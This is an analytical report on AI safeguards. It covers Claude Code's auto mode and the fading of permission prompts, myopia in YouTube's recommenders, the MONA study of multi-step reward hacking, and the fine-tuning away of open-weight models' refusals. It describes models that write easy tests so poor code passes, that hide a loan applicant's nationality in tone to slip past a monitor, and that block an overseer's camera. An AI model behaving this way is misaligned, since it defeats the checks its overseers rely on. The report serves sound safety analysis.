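Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (24 March 2026) described asking every time as "a safe default" with one large drawback, which was that users couldn't start a big job and walk away. The post introduced auto mode as a research preview for Team plan customers. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action in the user's place, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way or asks the user.

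For several months, users had to turn on auto mode themselves. Anthropic added it to the cheaper Pro plan in May, according to its *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), and made it generally available on 10 July. Anthropic then announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, unless the user or an administrator had already set a different mode.

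Large organisations and people who use Claude through cloud providers kept manual approval a little longer. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that a version released in late September made auto mode the default for terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. On 22 October Anthropic said it would extend this default to most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Asking first had been the normal way to use Claude Code for about eighteen months.

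Users can still return to manual approval at any time. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Claude Code also has a few actions it doesn't approve automatically in any mode, such as deleting certain critical folders, and users can add others.

OpenAI's Codex and Cursor's coding program both have a similar mode called Auto-review. In Cursor's version, about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. A developer tired of permission prompts could therefore switch to a rival product, although Anthropic didn't give this as its reason for the change.

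### What users had already done to the prompts

Anthropic's stated reason was that people had stopped reading the permission prompts. Claude Code users approved 97% of them. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), had put the figure at 93% and used the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate is weak evidence of this on its own, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them.

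People's settings are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written at least one standing permission for shell commands, and Anthropic found that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many users had allowed it to run any Python program, which permits almost anything, including deleting files or sending them elsewhere.

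This limit was unusually easy to remove. Fine-tuning takes some skill and a copy of the model, whereas a Claude Code user could turn off a permission prompt by choosing "don't ask again", or turn off all of them by starting the program with one extra option. Anthropic named that option "dangerously-skip-permissions", but the name apparently deterred few people.

A sensible developer might approve prompts without reading them properly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the developer sees 200 prompts a day, needs ten seconds to read each one properly, and meets one dangerous command in every 10,000 prompts. Reading every prompt takes 33 minutes a day, or about 28 hours over the 50 working days it takes, on average, to reach one dangerous command. Clicking yes after one second takes less than three hours over the same period. The developer is certain to save about 25 hours,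 while the accident may well happen to somebody else or not at all.

The prompts are also hard to judge, even for someone who tries. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that human review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, with some overlap, the prompt had given the user too little information to judge the action. A prompt typically shows the command but not its effect on the files, so a short, familiar-looking command may run a long script that the user has never opened.

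Anthropic has a product to sell, so similar findings from outside researchers are useful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files and 36% for accessing the internet and outside services.

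Even careful developers often approved actions without reviewing them. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often did this for at least one type of action, compared with 67% of the rest, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do it than those who knew of none (70% against 43%). Heavier users probably hear of more incidents and see more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than the others for six of the seven types of action.

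The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and they don't represent developers in general. The researchers also discarded nearly two thirds of the submissions as incomplete, careless or suspicious. Still, respondents had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

Developers who tired of permission prompts did not necessarily want to give up protection. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115 more, and warned in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. Customers were already working on a replacement for the prompts before auto mode existed, at least where someone other than the tired engineers had a say. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, engineers hated the prompts, but the security and legal side considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions.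 According to Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), an engineer named Kai Zhou had begun building his own substitute, which used a small AI model to approve the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by around 750 sessions. Manual approval was still the default at the time.

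Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step, which makes interruptions rarely necessary, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong.

That is plausible, and it would mean that one form of supervision had partly replaced another. But the reasons people gave for interrupting, as Claude classified them, had little to do with danger. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. So people were watching at least some of the time, mostly to check the quality of the work. An interruption also comes too late to stop a command that deletes a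 folder in a fraction of a second.

Another weakness of the comparison is that people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and some of them may have trusted it from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

Among companies that build on Claude through Anthropic's public interface, humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic thinks it often mistook unsupervised actions for supervised ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which Gwern's use of Amdahl's law would predict. People therefore give up the prompts first on long jobs, where an agent has the most chances to go wrong.

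Based on the study, Anthropic argued that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and step in. The company would prefer to avoid such a rule, but on the evidence of Wu and colleagues it is probably right, because even a law that stopped competitors from selling agents without prompts couldn't make people read the prompts.

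### People against the automated check

For a comparison reported in the August announcement, a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment with ordinary permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with what auto mode did with the same commands.

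The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that each caught and the other missed, from which the full table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

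The second column bears on whether to keep both safeguards. The check missed 116 commands, and people caught only 6 of these. They would have caught about 16 if their catch rate had been the same as for the whole set. This is probably because commands that the software classes as harmless tend to look harmless to people too. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the success rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also bring back every prompt.

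Testers also became less attentive during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check did equally well throughout. People hired to monitor self-driving test cars have lost concentration in a similar way. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so many of them would work at the lower refusal rate for part of each day.

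The project wasn't the testers' own, and developers might well read a command more carefully if it would erase a year of their own work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful, and the commands were meant to be obvious. Real developers may do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do more than six times as well to match the check.

A more serious gap is that the announcement doesn't give the experiment's false alarm rate. A check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands and been useless. Auto mode is unlikely to come close to that, since only about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto contained a block. One engineer there told Vorwerck that when the check stopped him, "it made sense and explained why".

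Using obviously harmful commands also favours the check in one respect, because the experiment didn't test how much a person's background knowledge helps. Many harmful actions look ordinary and are harmful only because of something the developer knows, for instance that customers are using a database with "test" in its name. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it conceded that the mode may let risky actions through if it lacks this sort of context.

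*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands, such as booking a ride to the airport. Some had to approve each action, some had to approve only the actions that an AI model picked out, and some wrote general rules in advance. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the person had asked for. The model picked out all seven, along with three others.

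People did worse, explicitly approving most of the overreaching actions, according to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results. Rules written in advance blocked fewer of these actions than either of the other methods, which matters for the half of Claude Code's command-line users who had written standing permissions. The results also suggest that an automated check loses much of its value if a tired person makes the final decision on every action it flags. Auto mode partly avoids this problem by blocking the action first and leaving Claude to find another way.

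Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted much of Anthropic's case. He thought asking people to click "OK" every few steps was never going to produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also worries less about accidental mistakes than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file it reads.

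Anthropic had hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test this, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the company's three newest models in auto mode. Even without the check, the same models resisted all but 0.09% of attempts, so the test provides little evidence of what auto mode adds. Another outside group, Apollo Research, found more weaknesses using artificial attacks. Anthropic made changes in response, and the check then missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%.

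Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He concluded that it was better to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm. This would restore a limited design, one stricter than permission prompts because it works even when nobody is paying attention.

### Real sessions and the value of not asking

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only data from customers who allow it. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

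These figures do not show that auto mode reduced harm, because users chose their own mode. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, turns auto mode off when he works on live infrastructure and checks each step himself. If many users do the same, manual sessions contain the most dangerous work, and more of them will go badly however carefully users read the prompts.

Counting only flagged sessions causes a second distortion. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which involve serious harm. Auto mode sessions run longer, which gives the safety system more minor things to flag. If it flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including the six harmful ones in each mode, then 6.3% and 2.4% of flagged sessions involve serious harm. These match the reported figures, although neither mode is safer. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds little to it.

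The prompts may also slow developers down. On the Team and Enterprise plans, people who used auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes for review than those who didn't. Enthusiasts adopt new features first and would probably have submitted more anyway, so 25% is best treated as an upper estimate of g, the advantage of dropping the limit. Submitted changes are also not necessarily useful improvements.

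Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Output rises by only a quarter, which Amdahl's law explains. If removing the prompts makes the whole process 1.25 times faster, waiting for approval had taken up 20% of the time, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25. The other 80% went to things auto mode doesn't change, such as the agent's own work and deciding what to build. Still, 20% is a lot of a developer's time for prompts that, by Anthropic's own test, catch roughly one dangerous command in seven.

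### Why people still read plans

Claude Code also asks for approval in plan mode, where the agent studies the project, writes out what it intends to do, and waits for the user to accept the plan before it edits any files. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read the plans even though they click through the requests.

Several differences between plans and commands probably contribute. A user may see only one plan per job but dozens of commands. The plan is in ordinary language and describes what the user wants, which they know better than any software does. Rejecting a wrong plan also has an immediate benefit, because it saves an hour of wrong code, while refusing a harmless command only causes a delay.

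The survey by Wu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People are good at noticing when an agent is building the wrong thing, and they keep checking because they often find such mistakes.

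Plan approval protects against accidents less than the 39% suggests, because many of those rejections must concern taste or design rather than danger. A sound plan can also go wrong in execution. For example, "clean up the old files" may be a reasonable step, but the agent can still delete the wrong folder.

Even this limit faces some pressure. Ayman Nadeem built a coding app called Nuanced around careful planning, and it failed. In *Plan mode is dead*, Nadeem (2026) explains that as models improved, they could reliably make more decisions without asking, and that users had little interest in long plans written by AI. He says of his own product's documents, "My eyes kept glazing over". This is approval fatigue again, caused by length instead of repetition. He still thinks it matters more than ever that people understand what they are building.

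Aleinikov notes that Anthropic hasn't removed plan mode, but it is no longer the usual first step. He still recommends it for large changes and unfamiliar projects. Since people now have to choose it, those who see a plan are increasingly those who wanted one. This may keep the rejection rate high even as fewer jobs include a planning step.

### Erosion, then replacement

Users had weakened the approval prompt before Anthropic replaced it. During 2025 and the first half of 2026, they switched prompts off, wrote broad permissions and clicked yes without reading, and in most cases no other safeguard took the prompt's place. By August 2026, the default that Anthropic gave up offered far less protection than its design suggested. For the typical user, who approved almost everything, the automated check replaces that protection and very likely improves on it. Some of Anthropic's figures are too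 favourable, but independent studies also find that most people don't scrutinise these prompts.

The change of default may not affect many of the users who would gain the most from it, those who had removed every safeguard. Users who had already set a different default keep it, and Anthropic says only that some of them may see a one-time offer to switch. Anyone who set Claude Code to skip all permissions in 2025 could still be working that way.

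Developers who read each command lose a safeguard that worked when they move to auto mode. They can go back to manual approval, and some do for work where a mistake would do the most harm. Zhou reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," Kunsman told Vorwerck. Anthropic also advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The permission requirement survives for fewer actions, and it probably works better for them, because someone who sees five prompts a day has a chance of reading all five.

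The case is weakest for people who received auto mode in other Claude apps in the autumn. Anthropic's data come from Claude Code, where the users are mostly programmers and the dangerous actions are mostly commands. An office worker whose agent handles email and calendars faces other kinds of mistake, such as sending a confidential attachment to the wrong client, and nobody can test that message before sending it or recall it afterwards. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but that does not show how well auto mode works outside Claude Code.

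A shared check also carries a risk that the prompts didn't, because an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit everyone who relies on it, possibly on the same day. When thousands of tired people approve commands, they don't all make the same mistakes, so an attack that fools one of them may not fool the next. An experiment that counts single commands can't measure this risk, which is the best argument for Willison's preference for keeping dangerous tools and data out of the agent's reach.

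## Short-horizon recommendation systems at YouTube

Myopia changes what a system learns to do, so unlike an approval prompt, it works without an attentive user. Alignment researchers value it because it removes the incentive for many harmful plans at once, including plans nobody has thought of. For example, a myopic system has no reason to make its users easier to please next month or to gather money and computing power for future use.

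Gwern used YouTube's recommender as an example in his case against tool AIs. It was myopic because clicks and viewing times are easy to record and predict, while planning ahead for about a billion users and a hundred million videos is hard. Its myopia was a by-product of the engineering, not a safeguard, so its removal is weak evidence about whether a company would keep a limit it had adopted for safety. The case is more useful for finding out how much myopia hurts performance, because YouTube could run versions with different horizons side by side.

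### How far ahead a recommender looks

At each time t, a recommender that plans ahead picks the video with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵏ × r(t+k), added up over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on

Here r(t+k) is the reward k steps later, such as minutes watched, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. When γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the system is myopic.

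Suppose video A brings 10 minutes of viewing now and 2 in the next step, while video B brings 8 now and 6 in the next. A myopic system picks A. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, A is worth 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 and B is worth 8 + 0.9 × 6 = 13.4, so a non-myopic system picks B. The two videos tie at γ = 0.5, where both are worth 11, and B is worth more at any higher γ.

B's later minutes might come from introducing viewers to a subject they come to love, or from leaving them too anxious to stop watching. The formula counts those minutes equally. Myopia removes the reward for causing anxiety, but also the reward for sparking a new interest.

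How short-sighted a system is in practice also depends on what its immediate reward measures. Until 2012 YouTube's recommender optimized for views, and video makers responded with exaggerated titles and salacious thumbnails. According to The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), YouTube then gave more weight to watch time. Under such a rule, a recommender can still choose one video at a time, but its reward depends on the next twenty minutes as well as the next click. A company can therefore make a system less short-sighted while leaving the discount factor γ at zero.

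### Two live experiments

YouTube chooses videos in two stages. Several programs pick candidates from the whole catalogue, and a ranking model then scores the candidates and fills the page. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a candidate-picking program trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE. The reward was zero for any video the user ignored. For other videos, it was based on the user's activity over a period of 4 to 10 hours.

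Chen and colleagues tested three changes to this program on live users. When they let it learn from some less predictable recommendations, watch time rose by 0.07%. Its data came from earlier recommenders and so favoured whatever those had promoted. Correcting for this bias had no significant effect on watch time, though people viewed 0.53% more videos. Finally, they adjusted the training to account for a page showing many videos at once, and watch time rose by 0.85%.

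Both groups in each test used the same reward and the same horizon, so the tests measured better ways of training a system that already looked ahead. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that no test varied the discount, so the results, including the 0.85% figure, don't show whether looking ahead contributed anything. The New York Times described the new system as "a kind of long-term addiction machine", but its horizon was only 4 to 10 hours.

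Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested removing myopia much more directly in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*. They call the ranking model's existing scoring rule myopic because it used the immediate engagement expected from each video. Their method, SlateQ, replaced that prediction with an estimate of the user's engagement over several days, giving less weight to later visits. They kept the model's other predictions, neural network design and inputs the same, so the comparison with the old model was fair.

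The test ran for three weeks on a small fraction of users, who spent more time per session than those who got the old rankings. Ie and colleagues call the gain consistent and significant but show its size only on a graph. In one of their simulations, users chose videos differently than the system assumed, but the version that later went live still achieved about 2% more total engagement than the myopic version. Its recommendations also had higher average quality, so a longer horizon doesn't necessarily make content worse.

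### Why a gain under 1% was enough

Minmin Chen told a conference in February 2019 that reinforcement learning had raised views across YouTube by nearly 1%. The New York Times calculated that, at YouTube's size, this could mean millions more hours of viewing a day and millions of dollars more in advertising revenue a year. A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company had adopted reinforcement learning, but disputed Chen's claim that it was the most successful change in two years.

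In the market model from the start of this report, a growth advantage of 0.85% per cycle would take about 260 cycles to bring unlimited versions from a tenth of the market to half. But YouTube could measure a small gain, decide that it was real, and change the system for everyone without waiting for competitors to take its customers.

Few companies have enough users to measure such small changes in watch time. If the standard deviation of watch time across users equals the mean, an experiment needs roughly 220,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.85% change, and about 32 million in each group for a 0.07% change. A service with 50,000 customers might keep its recommender myopic simply because it can't measure what it would gain by changing.

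Chen and colleagues report that their method became the production model, so at least one nominating program at YouTube continued to look ahead after its experiment ended. Ie and colleagues don't say whether YouTube also kept SlateQ. Their description of the ranking model shows that one part of a service can plan ahead while another remains myopic. Only YouTube, not its users, could change the horizon.

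Myopia also hadn't protected users from everything people fear from recommenders. The newspaper's main example is Caleb Cain, who began watching far-right videos after a recommendation in late 2014 and was a committed follower by November 2016. If YouTube launched reinforcement learning in the two years before February 2019, it did so after his politics had changed. A recommender that considers only the next video can still gradually change someone's views as a side effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes the general point that removing an incentive for a behaviour doesn't prohibit it.

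Still, the incentive matters. "We can really lead the users toward a different state," Chen said in her talk, meaning that the system no longer had to recommend what was familiar. YouTube's spokesman gave a milder account, saying that reinforcement learning corrected a bias towards popular videos. Since 2019, the company has also recommended fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules, and it says that traffic to them fell significantly. Because such measures target particular content, they would not stop a recommender from cultivating a harmless but time-consuming habit. They therefore replace at most part of the protection that myopia gave.

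### Most recommenders are still short-sighted

Much of the industry has apparently not followed YouTube. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) write in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that developers still typically train recommenders on immediate signals such as clicks. Even some recent systems that use reinforcement learning, such as OneRec, mainly learn to agree with a ranking model and do not optimise long-term reward, so the name of a training method is a poor guide to how far ahead a system optimises.

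Matveev and colleagues trained a music recommender on whole listening sessions with γ = 0.9. A "like" earned 1 point, and listening to a full track earned 0.1. On a large public dataset, their system had a higher estimated reward per session than systems trained to predict the next track. No live users took part, so the estimates came from old listening records and a model of how listeners respond.

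They also found a way to add foresight without retraining. Before recommending a track, the system simulates the listener's later responses to several options and picks the one with the highest predicted total return. More simulation produced higher predicted returns from the same trained recommender. If this works on real listeners, someone could turn a myopic recommender into one that plans by attaching a simulator, much as Auto-GPT turned a chatbot into an agent.

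Companies gain widely varying amounts from replacing a myopic system with one that plans ahead. Rawat describes a Facebook system that decides whether to send a notification. Reinforcement learning replaced a model that couldn't capture benefits arriving long after the decision, and activity and "meaningful interactions" rose. In a one-week test on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, using a score for the long-term value of newly listed products raised their sales by 18% compared with a ranking based on predicted clicks. Facebook's software also checks whether present actions affect later conditions, because planning ahead has no advantage where they don't.

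These examples are skewed towards successes, because companies seldom publish their failures. Rawat finds that reinforcement learning is still rarely deployed outside games, robotics and language models. Matveev and colleagues list the obstacles as sparse feedback, uncertainty about what to reward, demanding infrastructure and difficulty testing systems before release. Recommenders seem to have stayed myopic mainly because long-horizon optimisation is difficult, so they become less likely to stay that way as the tools improve.

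### Selection can bring foresight back

Setting the discount factor γ to zero may not be enough to keep a system myopic. A recommender that tries to predict clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that a system's behaviour changes the data it later receives. A myopic learner has no incentive to cause such a shift, because the benefit arrives only in later steps. Krueger and colleagues asked what happens when another process selects among many myopic learners.

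They mostly studied population-based training, a common way to tune AI systems. It trains many learners in parallel, compares their scores at regular intervals, and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also makes small random changes to settings such as learning speed. No individual learner's objective includes future rewards.

In their clearest test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. In each round it cooperates or defects. Cooperating costs half a point now and brings a full point in the next round, and every round also carries a fixed charge of half a point:

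| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | +0.5 | 0 |

Whatever happened in the last round, defecting scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round, so a myopic learner should always defect. But the selection process compares learners by their average scores. A learner that cooperates with probability p in every round averages (p − 1) ÷ 2 points, which is −0.5 if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. The process therefore copies the cooperators.

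Krueger and colleagues found that the basic myopic learners almost always ended up defecting without the outer selection. When it was added, large populations often cooperated, even though every learner still trained with γ = 0. Cooperation was more likely in larger populations because they contained more unusual learners to copy, and frequent comparisons created more opportunities for selection. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it represents any immediate sacrifice that changes the world to the learner's later advantage.

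A second test, using a simple prediction task, gave the same result. The learner had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess was zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable in the next round. Populations under selection learned to make this worse guess because it made the next round easier.

Cooperation sometimes persisted without selection. Q-learning, a standard method, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with γ = 0 and no outer process. It learned from its own recent behaviour, in which cooperation usually followed earlier cooperation, so it credited the present choice with a reward that the previous one had earned. Developers who set γ to zero still need to test how the system behaves.

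Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing a type of article increased the reader's interest in it, and readers who disliked the articles they saw used the service less. They compared ordinary training with population-based training of 20 learners, over 20 trials. Selection among the learners improved the predictions sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so a weak system might pass a test for this problem that a stronger one would fail.

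The simulation can't show that real recommenders do this, because the ways articles change readers were built into it. It shows that selection can speed up such changes if they are possible.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that sacrifices something now leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so it no longer outscores its rivals. Context swapping cut the unwanted behaviour in the two simple tests nearly to the level seen without selection, although small populations with very frequent comparisons still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

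Something similar could happen at a company that never uses population-based training. When engineers test several versions of a recommender for a week and keep the one with the most watch time, they favor any version that made its users keener to watch during that week, even if each version optimizes only for the next video. There is no evidence that YouTube's tests had this effect, and choosing among a few versions is much weaker selection than Krueger and colleagues applied. Moving users between versions every day would be the equivalent of context swapping, but the company could then no longer measure lasting effects on users, which is often the purpose of a long test.

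### Foresight from an overseer

Myopia would cost less if a short-sighted system could get its foresight from somewhere else. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a study from Google DeepMind, proposed a way to do this. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI model, estimates how useful each action will be later, and the system receives that estimate as part of its immediate reward:

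reward for a step = immediate result + overseer's forecast of later value

The system then maximises this one number with γ = 0. In the earlier example, an overseer who expects video B to bring six more minutes, and approves of the reason, could add 0.9 × 6 to B's score. The myopic recommender would then choose B. If B brings those minutes by a trick the overseer doesn't foresee, it gets no credit for them.

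Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system combines several actions to get a high score in a way its designers would reject. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Two used a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had only two steps.

In the programming task, the model wrote tests for a piece of code, then the code itself. It earned points for valid tests and for code that passed them. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so that poor code would pass. Its measured score was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured score and wrote better code.

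The loan task tested whether a model would hide information in its own text. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that never mentioned nationality but described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

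The remaining task was a small grid on which a program had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so they could push both into the hole, but the fully myopic program didn't. When the overseer's forecasts were poor, a program needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but a range of horizons still worked well without leading to cheating. A designer may therefore be able to shorten a system's horizon without reducing it to a single step.

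The approval scores had to be forecasts rather than observed outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried generating the scores automatically by letting a frozen copy of the model finish each case and using the outcome as the score, but the hidden use of nationality returned. MONA therefore takes more work than training on outcomes, because it needs careful judgements of each step, while outcomes can often be collected with no extra effort.

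MONA loses almost by definition on the measure that each system was trained on. It also can't easily learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts at first took for a mistake. It doesn't prevent cheating in a single step either, such as writing code that just returns the expected test answers. Whether it can compete depends on what buyers can see. A customer who runs good tests on the programs would prefer the MONA model, while a lender who looks only at the share of correct decisions would prefer the model that discriminates.

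### Training on long tasks

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems available in January 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They advised developers to monitor for cheating first. Meanwhile, developers were moving towards longer horizons. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks to train the model behind a new version of Codex.

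Myopia hurts performance far more on tasks that are rewarded only at the end than it did at YouTube. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to fix a bug and earns one point if the program works at the end. With γ = 0, the first 199 steps earn nothing, so training can't distinguish useful steps from useless ones. Even with γ = 0.9, the first step gets credit for only 0.9¹⁹⁹ of a point, less than a billionth. A recommender gets some reward from almost every video that people watch, so it can do well by considering one at a time. The bug-fixing agent needs either a long horizon or someone to score its steps.

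MONA provides those scores, but the overseer would have to judge 200 steps without seeing whether the program worked. A developer could group the steps into perhaps ten stages and have the overseer judge each one. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately. They tested language models only on two-step tasks, so we don't know whether this would produce a coding agent that anyone would buy. A rival who trains on the final result needs only automatic tests.

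Training on long tasks doesn't by itself reward plans that extend beyond the task. If the reward stops when the task ends, an agent gains nothing in training from an advantage in a later task. Selection among finished models could weaken this boundary, as it did for Krueger and colleagues' learners. For example, a coding agent that leaves its work hard for anyone else to maintain earns no extra reward in training if the customer returns. But if the developer compares several models by how many customers come back after three months, it may keep that agent.

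## Refusals and missing knowledge in open-weight models

Only YouTube could change how far ahead its recommender looked. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that kind of control when it publishes the weights. Nobody can recall the copies, so a limit lasts only if it is part of the model and survives other people's modifications.

Trained refusals and missing knowledge take very different amounts of work to undo, though they look alike to a user who asks for a computer virus and doesn't get one.

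### Why refusals are easy to lose

A language model learns most of what it knows from an enormous body of text. It usually learns to refuse requests afterwards, in a much shorter stage of training that teaches it how to respond to users. Refusal training changes when the model uses its knowledge but removes little of it.

Someone who wants to remove the refusals therefore doesn't have to teach the model anything new. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred or fewer steps of further training consistently undo the safeguards developers add at this stage. A step is one small adjustment to the model's parameters.

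A company can also remove a model's refusals by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's refusals, though less than deliberate attempts did. A likely reason is that ordinary training data contains few refusals. If a travel company fine-tunes a model on 5,000 past customer conversations that all called for a helpful answer, the training pushes the model towards answering and does nothing to preserve its refusals. The company might not notice the change, because customers asking about flights rarely make requests that the model should refuse.

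The finding also applied to closed models. OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through its own service, so customers could weaken the model's refusals without access to its weights. But a company that runs the service can test the altered model and switch it off, which the publisher of an open-weight model can't do.

By 2025 researchers had stronger safeguards, but fine-tuning could still disable them. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal processing. When they fine-tuned the protected models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the protection soon stopped working. The models were small and the test covered one subject, so we can't infer from it how fast a large commercial model would lose its refusals.

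The travel company would keep whichever version handled bookings best, whether or not it still refused harmful requests. (An agent that learns from its own experience can lose refusals in a similar way.)

### How many altered copies exist

Other people remove refusals on purpose and publish the resulting models, mostly on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. These models are usually called "uncensored". NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives legitimate reasons to want one. Security researchers may need a model that will discuss attacks, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. One person NPR interviewed worried that a model that never objects could encourage isolated users in their darkest ideas.

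*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey from September, found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories (folders that hold a model or a dataset) associated with the removal of safeguards. Only 3,471 held original uncensored models. Another 8,164 held copies compressed to run in less memory, 547 held blends of several models, and 178 held malicious datasets. The compressed copies outnumber the originals by more than two to one, and they would stay in circulation if the originals were deleted.

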